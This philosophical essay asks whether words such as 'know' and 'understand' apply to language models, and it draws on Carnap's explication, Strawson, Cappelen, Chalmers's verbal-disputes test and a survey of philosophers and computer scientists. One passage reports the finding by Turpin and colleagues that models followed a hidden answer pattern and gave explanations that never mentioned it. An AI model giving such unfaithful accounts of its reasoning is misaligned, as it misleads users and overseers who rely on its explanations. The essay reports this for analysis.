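Drew McDermott made an early version of the charge in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976). He complained that his fellow researchers named parts of their programs after what they hoped those parts would do. A programmer who calls his main loop UNDERSTAND, he wrote, is "(until proven innocent) merely begging the question" (quoted in *wishful mnemonics*, 2023). McDermott suggested that the programmer call it G0034 instead and see whether he can still convince anyone that it does some part of understanding.

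Some programs of the time stored what they "knew" as a network of labels, with HAPPINESS joined to STATE-OF-MIND by a link called IS-A. Read the Sequences' *Truly Part of You* recounts McDermott's suggestion to rename STATE-OF-MIND as G1073, which makes the entry look much less impressive. The program contained nothing about happiness except the label, so English-speaking readers had been supplying the meaning.

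Dr. Dobb's, a magazine for programmers, draws the stronger conclusion from McDermott's paper that a program will never understand language, or at least not as a human does. Renaming a program's parts can't show that, since a woman would understand as much as before if an anatomist numbered every part of her brain instead of naming it. The test only removes the support that a suggestive name seemed to provide, and one then has to look at what is left.

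Nobody names a language model's weights, but researchers do name the patterns they find in it. If the Anthropic researchers had called their "spider" pattern P1 and their "ant" pattern P2, replacing P1 with P2 would still have changed the model's answer from 8 legs to 6, and the result would be just as striking. But if they had called their "global workspace" region W, a reader would learn that W is small and that the model needs it for two-step questions, and she would probably not start wondering about consciousness.

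### Who walked on the Moon?

In *Talking about large language models*, Shanahan (2024) argues that when people give a model the words "The first person to walk on the Moon was" and it continues with "Neil Armstrong", they are really asking which words are likely to come next, given how words occur in a vast body of human writing. The same goes for "Twinkle, twinkle", which the model continues with "little star", and for a sentence about where Frodo Baggins went after the ring was destroyed. The bare model does the same kind of thing each time, although a reader sees a historical fact, a line from a nursery rhyme and an event in a novel.

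Shanahan argues that knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. If they were the same, someone who knew that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle" would thereby know that twinkle twinkle little, which is nonsense. He is right that they differ, but one system could have both kinds of knowledge. A schoolboy who learns which answer his examiner wants may also learn some geography. Shanahan adds that a bare model knows nothing because all it fundamentally does is predict sequences, which comes close to what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy.

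It also isn't obvious why predicting words should be what the model *really* does. One can describe a model at several levels, and Storrs-Fox's *How To Think About Large Language Models* reports that Shanahan himself did so in an Oxford talk. An engineer could say that the model only multiplies numbers, and a physicist that it only moves charges. Shanahan explains in a footnote that he uses "really" to ask whether we would still want to apply a word to something once we had found out more about it, not to refer to a hidden metaphysical fact.

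Shanahan's better argument is that nothing counts as a belief about the world we share unless the believer can revise beliefs in response to that world. When Alice asks Bob what lies south of Rwanda, Bob can check a map or ask somebody, and change his mind if he was wrong. A model with fixed weights and no other equipment can't do this. But Shanahan accepts that "belief" is a little less misleading for a system that consults outside sources and corrects itself. Many chatbots now search the web before answering, so his argument gives less reason to withhold the word from them than from a bare model.

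Shanahan doesn't object to saying that a watch "does not realise" the clocks have changed, because nobody goes on to ask the watch to do better next time. But people do tell a chatbot to think step by step, and its answers often improve, so they have some reason to trust it as they would trust a person who thinks.

### Replacing a concept on purpose

Changing what a word means can be an improvement. In the first chapter of *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), Rudolf Carnap recommended doing so deliberately. His method, which he called explication, replaces a vague concept with a more exact one for some purpose. He judged a replacement by four criteria: similarity to the old concept, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. A fruitful concept helps people state general laws. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, simplicity matters only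 after the other three.

Temperature is a successful replacement for the everyday notion of warmth, although the two do not match exactly. On a winter morning an iron railing feels colder than a wooden bench even when both are at 2 degrees. But physicists can measure temperature and use it in laws about gases, and it agrees with what people feel often enough to count as a replacement.

The computer scientists' definition of knowledge in terms of local states does well on three of the criteria. It is exact and simple, and engineers have used it to prove that networks will work. It does badly on similarity, since it implies that a rock knows every theorem of logic. Instrumental knowledge has roughly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It is closer to what people ordinarily mean, but it is inexact, because nobody has said how wide a "wide range of tasks" has to be.

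P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that explication does not solve philosophical problems about everyday concepts. He compared it to giving a physiology textbook to a man who sighs that he will never understand the human heart. Even an excellent textbook would not help, because the man was talking about love. Similarly, someone who wonders whether her chatbot knows what it is telling her would not be satisfied to learn that its local state is compatible with only some possible histories.

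Carnap replied that ordinary language is like a pocketknife, useful for many purposes, whereas a scientist who needs very thin slices of tissue uses a special cutting machine. This is a good defence of exact definitions in network design but a weaker reply to Strawson, whose complaint was about people who had asked their question in ordinary language and wanted an answer to it. The dispute continues, and *Explication, Description and Enlightenment* describes a revival of Carnap's method in which Patrick Maher has defended it against Strawson. One plausible defence is that a result about the exact concept can be evidence about the ordinary one if the two are similar enough. But then somebody has to check how similar they are, which is much the same as what Strawson demanded. He thought that anyone who wants to clarify an ordinary concept with a constructed one must first describe how the ordinary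 one works.

In *Fixing Language* (2018), Herman Cappelen argues that people can keep talking about the same topic even when a word's meaning changes. "Salad" once applied mainly to cold green leaves and now covers bowls of fruit or pasta. If a cook in 1900 and a cook today both call salads healthy, it seems fair to report that they said the same thing about the same topic. Cappelen concludes that topics are coarser than meanings. A revised definition of "know" therefore does not change the subject just because it applies to some new things.

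Cappelen gives no exact rule for how much a word's meaning can change before the topic changes too. He also thinks nobody has much control over what words mean, so a philosopher who redefines "know" can't count on her readers to adopt the new meaning.

### Relativity and benzene

L. A. Paul answers the charge by pointing out that scientists also revise concepts without changing the subject. Her examples are relativity and the chemistry of benzene. Before Einstein, physicists assumed that two distant events either happen at the same time or don't. Relativity is still about time, but according to it, observers who move differently can disagree about whether the events are simultaneous, and neither is wrong. In the 1860s August Kekulé described benzene as a ring of six carbon atoms joined by alternating single and double bonds. Double bonds are shorter, so three sides of the ring should be about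 0.134 nanometres long and the other three about 0.154. In fact all six are about 0.140. Chemists still talk about the bonds in benzene, but they now say that some of the electrons belong to the whole ring and not to particular pairs of atoms.

Both revisions left people's familiar conclusions almost untouched. Suppose two bells at opposite ends of a 300-metre platform ring at the same time for someone standing on it. For a passenger passing at 30 metres per second, the gap between them is about

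v × d ÷ c² = 30 × 300 ÷ (3 × 10⁸)² = 10⁻¹³ seconds,

where v is the train's speed, d the distance between the bells and c the speed of light. That is a ten-trillionth of a second, so the railway can keep its timetable. If someone says that a chatbot knows which train to catch, by contrast, a listener who draws the usual conclusions about knowers may be badly wrong.

The scientists also had findings that did not fit the old concepts. Paul can claim something similar, since language models get thousands of unfamiliar questions right, and many people deny that the models have any beliefs. People who are right that often nearly always have beliefs and can defend them. Language models may be right that often without having beliefs or being able to defend them, which is a case our ordinary concept never had to cover.

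Perhaps "mass" is a better comparison than either of Paul's. In 1973 the philosopher Hartry Field argued that Newton's word did not refer to just one of two quantities that relativity distinguishes, relativistic mass, which grows with a body's speed, and rest mass, which does not. Physicists dealt with this by using a longer phrase, such as "rest mass", whenever the difference mattered. Yildirim and Paul did the same when they put "instrumental" in front of "knowledge" and kept "worldly" knowledge as a separate kind. The adjective protects them from the charge as long as it stays in place. An argument that begins with "instrumental knowledge" and concludes that language models know things is open to the charge because it has dropped the adjective.

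### What two professions mean by "know"

Fierro and colleagues took five definitions from philosophy, adapted each one for language models, and asked researchers how much they agreed with statements of the definitions. Of their 105 respondents, about 53 considered themselves philosophers and 38 computer scientists.

| A system knows a fact if it is true and... | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
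|---|---|---|
| the system believes it, along with what follows from it | 49% against | 52% for |
| the system believes it and has some justification | 47% for, 34% against | 57% for |
| the system believes it only because it aims at the truth | 62% for | 57% for |
| believing it helps the system make correct, relevant predictions | 60% against | 36% against, 31% for |

On the fifth definition, a system knows whatever is in its "knowledge bank", and 84 per cent of the philosophers and 57 per cent of the computer scientists rejected it. Fierro and colleagues associate it with Timothy Williamson, who holds that knowledge is too basic to analyse in terms of belief and justification. But Williamson also holds that nobody can know a falsehood, whereas on the most lenient version of the definition a model knows whatever it outputs. The definition therefore no longer describes knowledge as Williamson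 understands it, and respondents who rejected it did not necessarily reject his view.

The results for the other definitions should also be read with care, because the survey did not spell out that believers in the first sense must also believe everything that follows from their beliefs. Fierro and colleagues also suspect that the word "useful" put some people off the definition about prediction.

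In the survey, 11 per cent of the philosophers said that language models know something now, and 54 per cent said that they don't. The computer scientists split almost evenly, with 34 per cent saying yes and 31 per cent no, a difference of about one person. More people in each group, 24 per cent of the philosophers and 55 per cent of the computer scientists, thought that language models could know things in theory. Fierro and colleagues think that the two professions disagree because they hold slightly different definitions. That can't be the whole explanation, because a majority of each group accepted the definition about aiming at the truth, and people who accept it can still disagree about whether a language model aims at anything.

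One example applies the definitions to a small model, Llama-3-8B, and the fact that platypuses are mammals. The model answered that platypuses are mammals and have fur, but also that they lay eggs and that mammals don't. The last two answers together imply that platypuses are not mammals, so on the first definition the model did not know the fact. It did know it on the second definition, because it could explain step by step why platypuses count as mammals, and on the definition about prediction, because "mammals don't lay eggs" is nearly always right. The first verdict seems harsh, since a zoologist might also say that mammals don't lay eggs, just as people say that birds fly while knowing that penguins don't.

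### What follows from "she knows"

Strawson's demand suggests a practical test for whether a definition has changed the subject. We can list what people ordinarily infer when they hear that someone knows something, then check which of these inferences the definition preserves. If Maria knows that the last bus leaves at ten, then it does leave at ten, and her friends can rely on her about it. She can probably say how she knows, and if she tells them ten and they miss a bus that left at nine, they can blame her.

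In the table, "yes" means that the inference holds for everything that meets the definition.

| Definition | The fact is true | One can rely on the system about it | It can give its reasons | One can hold it to what it says |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local state that carries the information | Yes | Only if one can read the state | No | No |
| Reliably produced true belief | Yes | Yes, on questions of the right type | No | No |
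| Instrumental knowledge | Yes | Yes, on ordinary questions | No | No |
| Causal role that includes inference | Only if the definition adds this | Only if the definition adds a link to the facts | In part | No |
| Whatever best predicts behaviour (Newell) | No | No | No | No |
| Whatever the system outputs | No | No | No | No |

Newell's definition loses even the first inference, because it doesn't require what an agent "knows" to be true.

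Dropping an inference that we usually draw from "know" does not always change the subject. Many people know that Caesar crossed the Rubicon but have no idea where they learned it, and a dog can know that its owner is at the door without giving any reasons. When we say that a person knows something, only the inference that it is true holds without exception. We expect the other inferences to hold for an adult unless we are told otherwise, and the trouble with machines is that we often aren't told when they fail.

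The reasons a language model gives for its answers are a good example. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues showed models multiple-choice examples in which the correct answer was always (A). The models then tended to pick (A) on new questions, even when it was wrong, and justified it with arguments that almost never mentioned the pattern. People also invent reasons after the fact, so this does not completely distinguish machines from people. But a user who takes a model's explanation as a report of why it gave an answer is assuming something that none of these definitions guarantees.

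In his 1946 paper *Other Minds*, J. L. Austin, to whom Fierro and colleagues attribute the definition about prediction, compared saying "I know" with making a promise. Someone who says it gives others her word, and they can complain if she had no right to say it. The machine version of the definition requires correct predictions but no promise. The missing promise matters most when something goes wrong. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares for bereaved travellers. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal held the company responsible for the answer.

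Adding conscious experience to a definition would not restore these inferences. A gambler may be conscious of a hunch that red will come up next, but that is no reason to rely on him.

### Good informants

Craig's view that people developed the concept of knowledge to pick out good informants helps us decide which inferences matter most. He imagined a simple community whose members need true beliefs and must get many of them from one another. Someone in a tree can see whether a tiger is coming, and the people on the ground can't. They need a way to identify a good informant, meaning someone who is likely to be right, can tell them what they want to know, and can be recognised as likely to be right.

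A language model meets the first two conditions on many subjects but has trouble with the third. The model that answered "Berlin" to one wording and "Hamburg" to another presumably sounded equally sure both times. A user often can't tell which of two fluent answers to trust, whereas people on the ground can see who is up the tree. A chatbot that expressed doubt when it was likely to be wrong would be a much better informant, even if it got no more answers right.

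People now use the concept more loosely than this. A witness who saw the robbery and refuses to talk knows who did it, although she is useless to the police. Craig explained this by supposing that people came to want a word that would suit many inquirers with different needs, not just the person asking. So on his view a model might know something even if a particular user couldn't tell that it did.

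If a concept's job is what matters, a new definition keeps the same subject as long as it does the same job. Reliabilism does fairly well by this standard. The local-state definition does badly, because it covers rocks, which can't tell anyone anything. Cappelen doubts that concepts have jobs in any interesting sense, since the obvious job of the word "salmon" is to stand for salmon. Craig's account is more convincing for "know", which people use constantly to decide whom to ask. But he also thought that people treat informants as partners who share their purpose, unlike sources, which they merely exploit. Goddu and colleagues think a model has no purposes to share, so for them this would be a reason to call it a source rather than an informant.

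### Banning the word

In a 2011 paper, David Chalmers proposed a test for whether a dispute is only about a word. The two sides stop using the word and look for something they still disagree about that was part of the original dispute. If they find nothing, the dispute was merely verbal. People who argue about whether Pluto is a planet usually agree about its size and orbit, so they have little left to disagree about once they stop using the word "planet". People who argue about whether Oswald killed Kennedy can give up "killed" and still disagree about who fired the shots.

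In *Verbal Disputes and Philosophical Progress*, Chalmers says he thinks fewer philosophical disputes are verbal than Carnap did. He still values identifying the verbal ones because, as he explains in *Verbal Disputes*, once people move past a verbal disagreement, they either agree or see more clearly what divides them.

Without the word "understand", Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode would have little to argue about, since they already agree about the scores and about how LOOK-UP and EQUATION work. One of them might still insist that a program's structure matters more than its score, but would then have to say for what purpose, and the two would probably agree that EQUATION is better for planning a trip to the Moon and LOOK-UP for repeating the old test.

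Without the word "know", Goddu and colleagues can still disagree with Yildirim and Paul about whether a system that only predicts text could ever acquire the idea of making something happen. That question is about what training can produce, and experiments bear on it. The two sides can also disagree about whether a model has any purposes, though they might then need to ban the word "purpose" as well.

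The dispute about consciousness takes two forms. Suppose a functionalist and her critic agree that the chatbot Z teaches people about locks brilliantly and has no experiences. If the critic denies that Z understands locks, but neither of them can name another difference between their views, they are arguing about a word. If the functionalist instead thinks that anything organised like Z would have experiences, they still disagree whichever words they agree not to use, and it may be impossible to put their disagreement into simpler terms. Chalmers thinks that some concepts are bedrock in this way, and suggests that consciousness could be one of them.

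A purely verbal dispute can still be worth having. Classifying a courier as an "employee" may not change how he spends his day, but it can determine whether he gets sick pay. "Know" is similar, because people treat something differently when they think it knows things. If both sides stop using the word, the pharmacist may agree with the chatbot's makers about everything it does and still have a good reason to keep "knows" off the label.

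### Which words to use

Some writers would reserve "know" and "understand" for people and animals, or at least use them sparingly. Shanahan accepts saying that a model "encodes", "stores" or "contains" knowledge, as an encyclopedia does. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) suggests that even "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" may encourage readers to imagine a speaker with intentions. Grammar is probably not the main cause, since nobody imagines an intention behind a sign that "says" no parking. Conversation has a stronger effect, and the paper uses "linguistic pareidolia" to mean seeing a mind in fluent text, as people see faces in clouds. It adds that some attributions of mental states to machines could still turn out to be right.

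Others add an adjective to "knowledge". Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can acquire tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defines it. Suppose a language has ten names and ten verbs, which form 100 two-word sentences. A speaker might have a separate state for each sentence, or one for each word. In the second case, losing the state for one name would spoil exactly the ten sentences that use it, and Davies would credit her with tacit knowledge of what the name means because those sentences share a cause. An experimenter can look for the same pattern in a model, so the definition has real content. Krzanowski and Lipińska (2026), in *The Epistemological AI Turn*, also ask whether some other form of knowledge fits language models if justified true belief does not, and their subtitle ends with the plural "KnowledgeS". The risk is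 that each new system will get its own kind of knowledge, and the word will then mean very little.

Avoiding the words also has drawbacks. "The model's output is consistent with the capital of France being Paris" is clumsy, and it doesn't distinguish a fluke from an answer that stays the same however the question is worded. "The model knows it" at least suggests that the answer is stable. Cappelen and Dever would go further and use the words literally, because they think the models have the mental states the words describe. In their view, the impression of talking to an agent soon fades with ELIZA, a simple chatbot of the 1960s, but lasts with a modern model. Freire and colleagues answer that a better performance might just produce a stronger illusion.

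Critics who reserve "know" and "understand" for conscious beings can also be accused of changing the subject. Courts regularly decide what a company knew about a faulty product, and few people think a company has experiences beyond those of its staff. Someone who says "know" has always implied consciousness has to treat such findings as loose talk or explain them by what particular employees knew. The second explanation is often reasonable, though sometimes no single employee had all the facts.

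In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) recommends describing a system's abilities in functional terms, without treating fluent writing as evidence of beliefs or desires. He criticises two publishers' policies for stating that language models cannot replicate human creative and critical thinking, as if such thinking were either wholly present or absent. He would prefer that the publishers name specific tasks and say how reliably a particular system does them. He also wants such descriptions to cover the tools around the model and how the system selects each word, since the same model can perform quite differently in another product.

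The pharmacy might post a notice that reads, "This chatbot gave the correct maximum dose in 970 of 1,000 test questions. It often fails to warn customers who mention a higher dose without asking about it." The figures are invented, but a customer who read such a notice would not be inclined to accept line 4 of the chatbot argument, whatever she thought about the word "knows".
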